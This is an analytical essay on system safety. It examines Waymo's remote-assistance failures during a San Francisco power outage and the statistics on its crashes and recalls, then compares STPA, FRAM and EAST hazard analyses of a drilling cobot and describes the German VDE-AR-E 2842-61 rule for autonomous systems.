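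Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the outage. The total exceeds the number of cars because some stopped repeatedly. Waymo cautioned that it included stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and said that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo and two by first responders. The city counted at least four cars its workers had moved, and suspected that the true number was higher because the workers had more urgent tasks than keeping records.

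An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40 per cent more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. These calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car blocking the fire crew, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*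 (2026) recounts.

The hotline was supposed to be a backup for when remote assistance could not move a car, but the same event overloaded both. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text Waymo then too.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He seems right about the staffing and the late suspension, but the software contributed too, because one of its rules made cars wait for an answer. The city's records show delays rather than injuries, and officials acknowledged that they could not easily separate the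 effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

### A worked example of a queue

These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose that 800 cars share 10 remote agents and each car sends a request for help once every two hours, for a total of 400 requests an hour. If each takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents are busy for 200 of their 600 available minutes, or a third of the time. If requests arrive at random and independently, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives each request about a 1 in 400 chance of having to wait. On average, one car an hour waits, for about five seconds.

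Now suppose the lights go out and the same 400 requests arrive over five minutes. Ten agents can answer 20 requests a minute, but 80 are arriving. After five minutes they have answered 100, and 300 cars are still waiting. Clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes, so the last car to send a request waits 15 minutes. About 350 of the 400 cars wait longer than two minutes.

| Situation | Agents | Requests | Longest wait |
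|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 10 | 400 in 60 minutes | A few seconds |
| Power cut | 10 | 400 in 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | 400 in 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, half the requests | 10 | 200 in 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The first two rows have the same number of requests and the same time per answer, and differ only in when the requests arrive. A company that checked its staffing against hourly averages would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Avoiding a queue altogether would take 40 agents, who would be idle for more than 90 per cent of an ordinary hour. Reducing the number of requests from the cars is cheaper, and halving that number shortens the longest wait as much as doubling the staff does.

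The example also understates the workload agents would face in a real blackout. A car that gets across one dark junction soon reaches another, and may send another request. Agents would need longer to handle each request if the streets were full of stationary cars.

### Judging the service by its crashes

Someone who judges the driving system by its results could reply that all this matters less than how many people the cars injure, and on injuries the evidence for Waymo is strong. In September 2026, Waymo published results covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

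On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It takes the human drivers' crashes from police reports, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For its own cars, it uses the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
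|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86 per cent less frequent. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and in about 183 crashes that caused any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. A rough calculation from these counts, which treats the human rates as exact, gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in serious crashes and 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in all injury crashes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either reduction.

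Bias is a more serious concern than chance because Waymo runs the comparison itself, though it publishes the underlying data and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Waymo adjusts for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This step is contestable, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

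The results also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with fewer safety features. But even compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, according to a study with the insurer Swiss Re. The reduction in injury crashes was 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and it says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its cars also keep to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they seem unlikely to account for a difference this large.

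However, the results for those 271 million miles depended on remote agents' answers, depot maintenance and decisions to suspend the service, as well as on the driving software. Waymo describes remote assistance as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Outsiders cannot tell how many crashes the cars would have had without this help, because Waymo does not publish how often the cars request it. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's whole operation has been safer than human driving on ordinary days. They would be weaker evidence about the safety of a company that used the same software with half as many agents.

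### Faults that a whole fleet shares

The statistics also leave out most of the harm a blackout can do. They include only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, so they omit the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Even if they included all the harm, an average would be a poor guide to events that affect a whole fleet.

A fleet that drove 208 million miles a year, about Waymo's pace in early 2026, would have about 139 injury crashes a year at the rates above, compared with 784 for human drivers. If a hidden fault also caused 200 injury crashes in a single day once every ten years, the average would rise by 20 a year. The fleet would then have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82 per cent, but the city's hospitals would receive the victims of all 200 crashes on the same day.

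Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries could accept this and still prefer the robotaxis. But emergency services have limited capacity, and an injury does more damage when no ambulance is free. It is also hard to estimate from the past record how often such days will come, because the fleet may have been through only one or two large city-wide emergencies in the millions of miles it has driven. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

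Human drivers can also fail together, for example on an icy morning, but each learned to drive separately. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls covered all the cars that could make these mistakes, and far fewer had made them.

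Shared software also allows one update to correct every car, which nobody can do for human drivers, but the update has to work. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026. Waymo had already recalled its cars because some had passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA was checking whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix clearly did not end the problem, but nearly a year had passed since its installation, so the majority alone does not show that it had no effect.

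### What changed after the blackout

Waymo at first declined to tell the Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not the locations or durations of the stalls, which the city wanted for planning.

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. A new internal alert warns managers when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many people it had added. These measures directly address the mechanism in the queueing example, but they are most useful against another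 power cut. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could make cars stop for other reasons.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules needed to address. The city disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them. California law already required companies to have a phone line by July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. City officials also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

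Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned had refused to disclose how often remote staff helped their cars. The United States had no federal standard for this work, whereas German law sets duties for people who supervise driverless vehicles from a distance. Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, whose connection to the cars typically has a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. That criticism is less persuasive, because the research it cites on dangerous delays concerns remote driving, and a tenth of a second makes little difference to a car standing still and waiting for an answer. During the blackout, cars waited for minutes because agents were busy.

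In a more troubling incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agent was in Michigan, so distance does not explain the mistake. Waymo had told Markey that its software could reject unsafe suggestions, but here the car had correctly stopped and then moved because of the agent's wrong answer.

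## A collaborative robot examined with three whole-system methods

In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators worked out how machines, staff and companies had combined to cause harm only after it had happened. Engineers need to work this out before a machine hurts anyone, and safety researchers have developed several methods to help them. *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2021) applies three of these methods to a mobile robot that helps a worker drill holes in concrete.

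A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares a workspace with people without a fence between them. Most research on cobot safety deals with the robot's speed, its force and its distance from people. Adriaensen and colleagues cite a review of work from 2015 to 2018 in which 40 per cent of the research concerned avoiding contact and another 24 per cent detecting contact and reducing its harm.

This focus on the machine has advantages. A speed limit works no matter what the operator believes or how tired they are. A 500 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second has 250 joules of kinetic energy, and at a quarter of that speed it has about 16. Most industrial cobots still work separately from people or take turns with them, so limits on speed, force and distance probably cover most of the danger. The drilling robot is a harder case because it has to follow a person who stands between it and a wall, where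 even a slow machine can crush someone if it keeps pushing.

### The robot and its modes

The robot is an existing demonstrator with a lifting arm on a wheeled base. The operator guides the arm by two handles, which also work as a switch, so the robot detects the operator only when both hands are on them. The base behaves differently in each part of the job.

| | Travelling | Changing tools | Drilling |
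|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration setting | Off | On | On |
| Both hands on the handles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drill active | No | No | Yes |
| What the base does | Drives itself | Stays still | Follows the operator sideways |

While drilling, the operator faces the wall with their back to the base, and the drill hangs from the arm above them. The base moves along the wall from one hole to the next but must never steer towards the wall. A safety sensor can stop the base if it gets too close to someone.

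Adriaensen and colleagues had no access to a workplace that used the robot, so they invented the scenario from a press release, a video and their own engineering experience. They chose the conditions in the table themselves. Their study can therefore show what sort of hazard each method identifies, but not whether those hazards arise in a real factory.

The table covers only three of the eight possible combinations of its three yes-or-no conditions. If the operator lets go with one hand while drilling, for example, Adriaensen and colleagues expect the robot to enter a safe state. The designer also has to choose a behaviour for the remaining combinations, and an ordinary test of the machine could check all eight.

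### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In this model, accidents happen when the controls on a process fail to keep it within safe limits, even if no part has broken. The idea is close to Rasmussen's control loop, but Leveson describes what each controller does in more detail.

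A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. It sends commands, which Leveson calls control actions, to whatever is below it and receives feedback. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A thermostat's process model is a single temperature, while a robot operator's includes which mode the base is in. If the process model is wrong, a command that seems sensible can be dangerous. The remote agent in Austin who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no signals on presumably had a wrong process model of the bus.

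Analysts draw the controllers as a hierarchy, with commands going down and feedback going up. The hierarchy can extend above the operator to managers, regulators and lawmakers, who get feedback from audits and parliamentary hearings. Investigators can use the diagram to explain a past accident, and designers can use it to look for possible future ones with a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

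The diagram alone showed that gripping the drilling robot's handles moves the arm and also affects how the base behaves, which an operator might not realise. Adriaensen and colleagues also used the diagram to trace what would happen if drilling dust covered the safety sensor. In their design, the base would stop.

### One steering command from start to finish

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to the computer that controls the base. One of the computer's commands sets the steering direction of the wheels. The following example applies the whole procedure to that command and adds a supervisor with a production target, who was not part of the original analysis.

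Analysts start with losses, outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. Adriaensen and colleagues listed four: injury or death, damage to the robot, damage to the workplace, and failure to complete the job. Including the last one lets analysts see conflicts between safety and production, such as when an unnecessary safety stop protects people but delays the work.

Analysts next identify hazards, which in STPA are states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two of the hazards in the study concern steering. The robot might come too close to people or objects, or the base might not behave as its current mode requires. Analysts then turn the hazards into constraints. Steering commands must keep the robot a minimum distance from people, and if it gets too close anyway, it must detect this and stop.

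The third step is to draw the control structure. In simplified form, with the supervisor added, it looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Sets the number of holes per shift | Number of holes drilled |
| Operator | Selects the mode and guides the arm | Mode display, feel of the arm, sight of the robot |
| Mode controller | Tells the base which mode applies | Mode status |
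| Base computer | Steers and drives the wheels | Direction and movement of the wheels |

Analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. Adriaensen and colleagues tabulated only the first two for the robot, so the last two examples are illustrative.

| Kind of unsafe command | Steering during drilling |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The operator moves to the next hole and the base does not follow |
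| Given when it is unsafe | The base steers towards the operator and the wall |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The base moves sideways while the drill is still in the concrete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The base keeps moving after the operator has stopped |

The second row is the most worrying. If the base wrongly allows steering in every direction during drilling, it could creep towards an operator whose back is turned. Adriaensen and colleagues note that the movement might be too slight to notice.

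The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could arise or why the machine might not carry out a safe one correctly. The causes can lie outside the machine. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, which applies STPA to another cobot, gives the example of an operator who supplies the wrong component because of poor training or a misunderstanding about the job.

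One scenario for the drilling robot combines several of these findings. A fault leaves the base free to steer in any direction. Dust then covers the safety sensor, which stops the base. While the base is stopped, the operator can't tell that it is in the wrong mode. The operator wipes the sensor, restarts the robot and turns back to the wall, and the base starts creeping towards them. The sensor should still stop the base in time, unless a hurried wipe has left too much dust on the sensor.

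The supervisor's target affects how likely the operator is to wipe the sensor hurriedly. Suppose that a hole takes six minutes, that dust stops the robot after every fifth hole, and that cleaning the sensor properly and checking the mode takes four minutes. Sixty holes then take 360 minutes of drilling and 48 of cleaning, which fits into a shift with 420 working minutes. If the supervisor raises the target to 66 holes, the work takes 396 + 52 = 448 minutes, 28 more than the shift allows. A quick wipe without a check takes one minute, so the operator can meet the new target by doing this at 10 of the 13 stops. Because the supervisor sees only the number of holes, they conclude that the new target was reasonable.

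Each part of the scenario suggests a different safeguard. Adriaensen and colleagues would have the base accept only sideways steering during drilling. They would put a warning at the handles, where the operator is looking, and lock the arm during a safety stop so that the operator can feel that something is wrong. The manufacturer can build and test these safeguards, but someone at the customer's company has to take responsibility for having a supervisor count the stops and leave time for cleaning, because the manufacturer cannot enforce either.

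A mechanical lock on the steering would remove this hazard whatever the supervisor did. It would be the better fix, and STPA would be useful even if it led only to that. But the lock would not justify the narrow boundary, because the rushed cleaning would still affect every other hazard that depends on the sensor.

### How ordinary variation spreads

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, starts from work that goes well. Analysts list the functions, meaning the activities that people and machines carry out to get a job done. They describe each function by up to six aspects. For drilling a hole, these might be:

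| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The operator has lined up the drill |
| Output | What it produces | A finished hole, and some dust |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The base is in drilling mode |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Power and a sharp drill bit |
| Control | What guides it | A plan showing where the holes go |
| Time | What limits its timing | The end of the shift |

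The output of one function can become any of the other aspects of another function, and these links form a network. Analysts consider how each output normally varies, for example by coming late or being imprecise, and follow the effects through the network. Hollnagel does not treat variation as bad in itself, because people with limited time and incomplete instructions have to adjust what they do to get anything done. The danger is that several ordinary variations reinforce each other, which he calls functional resonance.

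Harder concrete, for example, takes longer to drill and produces more dust. The dust stops the base more often, so the operator falls behind and lines up the next hole less carefully. Suppose three conditions that nobody would report as faults each occur on one day in five: unusually hard concrete, an operator who is new to the job, and a short-staffed crew. If they are independent, all three coincide on one day in 125, or about twice in a working year.

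Adriaensen and colleagues needed 23 functions to describe a single drilling scenario with one worker. They sorted these into four groups: commands, physical results, sensing and mode changes. Guiding the arm belonged to two groups because it is a physical movement that also acts as a command to the base. In the network, it was only two steps away from every other group. This generalizes what the STAMP diagram showed about the handles. It also gives trainers a good reason to explain to operators what else happens when they move the arm.

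FRAM, unlike STPA, does not lead the analyst from each problem to a specific constraint, though the analyst can still add barriers, close feedback loops or reassign tasks. FRAM's network also shows which effects are possible but not which are likely. The number of possible one-way links between functions grows quickly, from 506 for 23 functions to 9,900 for 100.

### Tasks, people and information

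The third method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), uses three networks. A task network shows how tasks depend on each other, a social network shows which people and machines work together, and an information network shows what information they need and where it comes from. Analysts then combine the three and use standard network-analysis measures to find the most important points.

For the drilling robot, the task of managing the mode ranked first on four of the six measures that Adriaensen and colleagues used. It sent information along five links, while no other task used more than two, so a mistake there could spread widely. The task of handling the arm received information along nine links, the most of any task, and an operator may not be able to process nine inputs at once as a computer can.

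These figures look more precise than they are. The network contained only six tasks, and Adriaensen and colleagues warn that adding workers and robots would change the results. Their table also wrongly ranks a score of 0.236 below scores of 0.045 and 0.028. The rankings are best used to suggest where to look.

EAST started as a way to describe teamwork rather than to predict accidents. In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey proposed a "broken-links" version for assessing risk, in which analysts consider what happens when information fails to arrive or takes the wrong route. For the robot, analysts could ask what the operator would do if the mode display stopped updating.

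### What the agreement between the methods is worth

All three analyses identified the robot's modes as a central problem. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same researchers carried out all three and had written the rules for the modes. They had also chosen the drilling task because it was difficult to coordinate.

They conclude that component-focused methods could not have produced these insights, but they did not try one on the robot. An engineer checking the components one by one would probably have considered a wrong mode signal, and might well have found the creeping base. Such a search could more easily miss the safety stop that hides a wrong mode, because that case involves two problems at once, and analysts who consider one failure at a time may never combine them.

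The three methods also did not ensure a wide system boundary. Adriaensen and colleagues mostly kept to one operator and one machine, and their STPA diagram treated task assignment as an external input. Analysts can include a supervisor in any of these methods, but they have to choose to, and they need access to the workplace to find out what the supervisor actually does.

### Leveson and Hollnagel

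Leveson and Hollnagel both reject the idea that reliable parts are enough to make a system safe, but they disagree about what should replace it. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina's *Technical Report on Risk Assessment of Safety-critical Socio-technical Systems* summarises the dispute, which has produced three competing labels.

Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means having as few bad outcomes as possible. He thinks most industries take this view, and that it is no longer enough for complex systems. His alternative, "Safety-II", means having as many good outcomes as possible, and depends on people's ability to succeed under varying conditions. On this view, someone who studies only accidents learns little about how workers usually prevent them.

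Leveson replies that no single approach called Safety-I exists, because industries differ in how they manage safety. She also rejects the charge that existing practice is merely reactive, since engineers study past accidents to prevent future ones. She objects to Safety-II mainly because it concentrates on people and neglects the design of the system they work in. In her own approach, which she calls "Safety-III", engineers identify the losses that people consider unacceptable, then eliminate or control the hazards that could lead to them.

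She also argues that Safety-II still treats accidents as linear chains of events. That criticism doesn't fit FRAM very well, since FRAM is meant to trace how variations combine across a network. Her objection about design is stronger. Uber relied on a person to adapt when its software failed, and gave that person a job that people are known to do badly.

Rasmussen's finding that workers' adaptations can cancel out a safety improvement supports Hollnagel's view. A designer who has never watched anyone drill might make the dust sensor more sensitive, and operators already behind schedule might respond by taping over it. Watching normal work would reveal this risk earlier than drawing diagrams in an office.

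For the creeping base, however, Leveson's approach is more useful. The operator cannot adapt to a movement they cannot see, and they may have only seconds to react once they feel it, so the design has to prevent it. People's adaptations matter more for problems that develop slowly and visibly, such as dust and delays. An analyst can include such adaptations in STPA, because operators and supervisors are controllers in the diagram, but only after finding out what the adaptations are.

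### Whether STPA finds more hazards

The usual alternatives to STPA are two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, as in the earlier example of a trolley whose two brakes both fail. In FMEA, they list the ways each component can fail and work forwards to the consequences.

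Early comparisons favoured STPA. One team using STPA found all the causes that a fault tree analysis had identified for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus others involving software and design. Another found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses of a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that people who had helped to develop STPA were involved in such comparisons. Sulaman's team ran its own comparison on a car system that warns of a collision and then brakes.

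In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had students use all three methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes workshops that Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues ran in 2021 for people from the mining industry. One of their cases was an automated version of the longwall method that Trist and Bamforth had studied 70 years earlier.

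| Study | Analysts | Systems | Findings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 21 students in three groups | Train doors, anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision avoidance | STPA produced 44% of all listed safety requirements, FMEA 33%, fault trees 23% | STPA 116 minutes, FMEA 94, fault trees 88 |
| Sulaman and colleagues | One researcher per method | Collision avoidance in a car | STPA and FMEA gave similar results | About equal, by a rough estimate |
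| Hassall and colleagues | Eight or nine industry participants per workshop | Driverless haulage, longwall mining, a remotely run coal plant | STPA and three other methods gave similar information | About 75 minutes per method |

The student experiment is the most favourable to STPA and the most carefully controlled. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in it. STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA and took 23 per cent longer, so it produced slightly more requirements per minute. It also covered 70 per cent of the types of requirement, compared with 60 per cent for FMEA and 30 per cent for fault trees.

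However, the seven students in each group combined their results into a single list. The comparison therefore uses only nine lists, so one unusually good group could make a big difference. The students also had only two hours for each analysis, so the STPA groups may have run out of time.

The way Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements is a bigger problem. They divided the number from each method by the total from all three, and the shares add up to exactly 1. If two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the shares would have added up to more than 1. Either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for train doors, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The figures are therefore a good measure of the length of each list, but not of how many hazards only STPA could reveal.

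Sulaman and colleagues compared the hazards found by STPA and FMEA item by item. One researcher had already applied STPA to the car system, and a colleague then applied FMEA without looking at the earlier results. The team sorted the hazards into five types, including software errors, human errors and errors in how components interact, because STPA's supporters say it is better at finding these. The two methods gave similar results overall. But only one person applied each method, so a skilled FMEA analyst could have hidden a real advantage of STPA.

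The mining workshops tested the methods on automated systems that depend heavily on people, which is where STPA ought to do well. Besides STPA and a version of FMEA, participants used a general discussion of hazards called HAZID and a method called SAfER, which focuses on how people make decisions. They rated each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
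| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMEA with a ranking of risks | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The differences in effectiveness are too small to mean much with so few participants, and the organisers did not collect the final surveys from one of the three workshops. STPA always came last in the day, when people were presumably tired, and this may have lowered its score for ease of learning. Participants particularly liked drawing the control structure together, because it helped them agree on how the system worked. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough.

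The three studies suggest that STPA is at least as good as the older methods at listing hazards, but they do not establish that it is much better. It seems to take beginners longer. None of the studies tested it on a real company with real supervisors, where its wider diagram might matter most.

### From more hazards to fewer accidents

A longer list of hazards prevents an accident only if a hazard on it is real, the designers would otherwise have missed it, and they respond with a change that works. None of the three studies tested whether its hazards met all three conditions. A long list can do harm if engineers spend time on trivial hazards and neglect a serious one.

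Comparing the methods by counting accidents would be extremely difficult. Suppose robots analysed with FMEA seriously injure someone once every 1,000 robot-years, and using STPA would halve this rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to observe about 50,000 robot-years with each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make sure that the companies using STPA were not more careful in other ways.

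A more practical test would be to give the original design of a machine that later had accidents to analysts who don't know about the accidents, and see which method leads them to the causes. The test would not show whether a company would have acted on their findings, but it would at least distinguish methods that find real hazards from methods that only produce long lists.

### Dependence on the analyst

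Two people can apply the same method to the same machine and get different results. Someone who has never worked a night shift may not think of an operator who is half asleep, and they won't get the idea from a diagram. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina cite a review which concluded that even whole-system methods depend on the analyst's experience, knowledge and effort.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested a related whole-system method and found that individuals performed poorly with it. Pooling the participants' analyses improved the results significantly. Some apparent false alarms also turned out to be credible risks. Such a test is therefore hard to mark, because the experts' answer key may be incomplete.

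Pooling analysts' findings uncovers more hazards. If each analyst independently finds 40 per cent of the hazards, three together find 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. They will find fewer if they have the same background and therefore the same blind spots, so it makes sense to include an operator, a maintenance worker and a supervisor rather than three engineers from the same office.

This criticism applies to the older methods too, since somebody has to think of the failures in a fault tree. But supporters of whole-system methods are proposing a change in practice, so it is reasonable to expect evidence from them. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested three such methods for investigating accidents, including the one based on STAMP, and concluded that researchers still need to demonstrate that the methods work. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina cite another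 review, which found that 63 per cent of the articles proposing a new safety model in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019 included no validation.

### The missing probabilities

STPA and FRAM do not normally produce probabilities, although some researchers have added calculations to FRAM. This is a serious gap for safety assurance, because a list of scenarios without probabilities cannot show that a risk is acceptable. A manufacturer with 50 scenarios and money for ten changes also cannot decide from the list alone which changes to make.

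A defender of STPA can reply that many of the missing numbers would be guesses. Engineers can measure how often a brake valve sticks, but they have no comparable failure rate for a mistake in the specification or a supervisor who sets an unrealistic target. A fault tree that omits these causes gives a precise figure for only part of the risk.

FMEA's scores can also be misleading because they can understate differences in probability. Sulaman and colleagues rated severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the three ratings. A software error that stopped the driver from taking over the brakes scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and an attacker who imitated a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. On their scale, a probability rating of 4 meant about 10 per cent and a rating of 1 meant 0.01 per cent, so the first event was about 1,000 times as likely as the second. Its probability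 rating was only four times as high.

Engineers can still use probabilities where they have data, and use whole-system analysis to find what the calculation leaves out. Hassall and colleagues suggest such a combination for new systems, in which engineers first draw the STPA diagram, then use it to list what could go wrong with each command, and finally rank the results by likelihood and impact, as in FMEA. The drilling robot's manufacturer could measure how often dust blocks the sensor, but it would have to observe operators at work to estimate how often they skip the cleaning.

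## The German VDE rule: describing the whole application

Analysts studying the drilling robot could have included the supervisor and the production target in any of the three methods, but they did not have to. A German rule for autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, makes this wider view part of the design process. Developers first describe the whole application, including its users and surroundings, at what the rule calls the solution level. They then design the machine as one element of that application.

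### Who wrote the rule

VDE is a German association for electrical engineering and information technology. A VDE application rule is a technical specification that experts have agreed on by consensus. Companies do not have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to, as VDE (2018) explains for its power-grid rules.

A working group at DKE, the standards organisation that VDE runs jointly with the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), wrote VDE-AR-E 2842-61. According to VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the group included people from industry, business, research and consumer protection and was co-chaired by Henrik Putzer and Ralph Welge. VDE released the first parts in 2021 and announced the complete rule, which has six parts and almost 600 pages, in September 2023. The "61" refers to IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety.

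VDE charges for the rule, so the public evidence about its contents comes from shorter documents. The fullest free account of the solution level is *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a white paper by Putzer and Wozniak that the Bavarian research institute fortiss published in October 2020. The white paper inspired the rule, but the rule's current text may differ from it in detail.

The official abstract of VDE's *Entwicklung und Vertrauenswürdigkeit von autonom/kognitiven Systemen* (2021) confirms that the boundary is wider than the classic limits of a machine, because developers must also specify how the machine interacts with people and its surroundings. Part 3 covers the solution level, but the abstract of its current edition, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (July 2025), is mostly about management. A review by the Johner Institute, a consultancy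 for makers of medical devices, quotes several passages from the rule. These quotations are more useful than the review's praise, because Putzer contributed to the review.

### Why the existing standards seemed insufficient

Putzer and Wozniak saw two gaps in IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. First, they thought these standards implicitly assumed a closed environment, whereas an autonomous machine must cope with changing surroundings and with situations its designers did not foresee. Second, the standards did not explain how to use AI safely. Programmers can trace a written requirement to a particular unit of software, but a neural network's requirements are largely implicit in its training data.

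Other researchers had tried to close the second gap by adapting existing methods. One team examined 34 methods that ISO 26262 lists for developing software units and found that most could work for machine learning. Putzer and Wozniak objected that this research covered only the AI component, although autonomy affects every level of a design.

Their first criticism is somewhat overstated. As they acknowledge, the forerunner of ISO 21448 already covered foreseeable misuse, and the 2022 version also includes some remote staff. DIN's *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2011), the German edition of an international standard, applies to any industry where people work with machines. Putzer and Wozniak compare the first phase of their process, in which developers study how and where people will use the product, to a step in ISO 26262. Engineers were already considering a machine's surroundings,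 and the white paper adds a stage in which they design the work of people and other equipment together with the machine.

A dissertation from outside the working group gives some support for such a stage. In it, Koelln (2023) applies STPA to driverless vehicles and concludes that the hazard analyses in ISO 26262 are no longer sufficient on their own. Koelln also expects the organisations that operate vehicles to change, and argues that engineers need to analyse those changes too.

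### What counts as an autonomous/cognitive system

According to the Johner Institute, the rule defines an autonomous/cognitive system, or A/C-system, as "a technical system that is able to generate autonomous and cognitive behavior" and that is part of a solution. The definition is nearly circular, but it makes clear that whether a system qualifies depends on its behaviour rather than its technology. A machine can qualify without any AI, and the Johner Institute thinks that software that only checks a scan for cancer would not qualify despite using AI.

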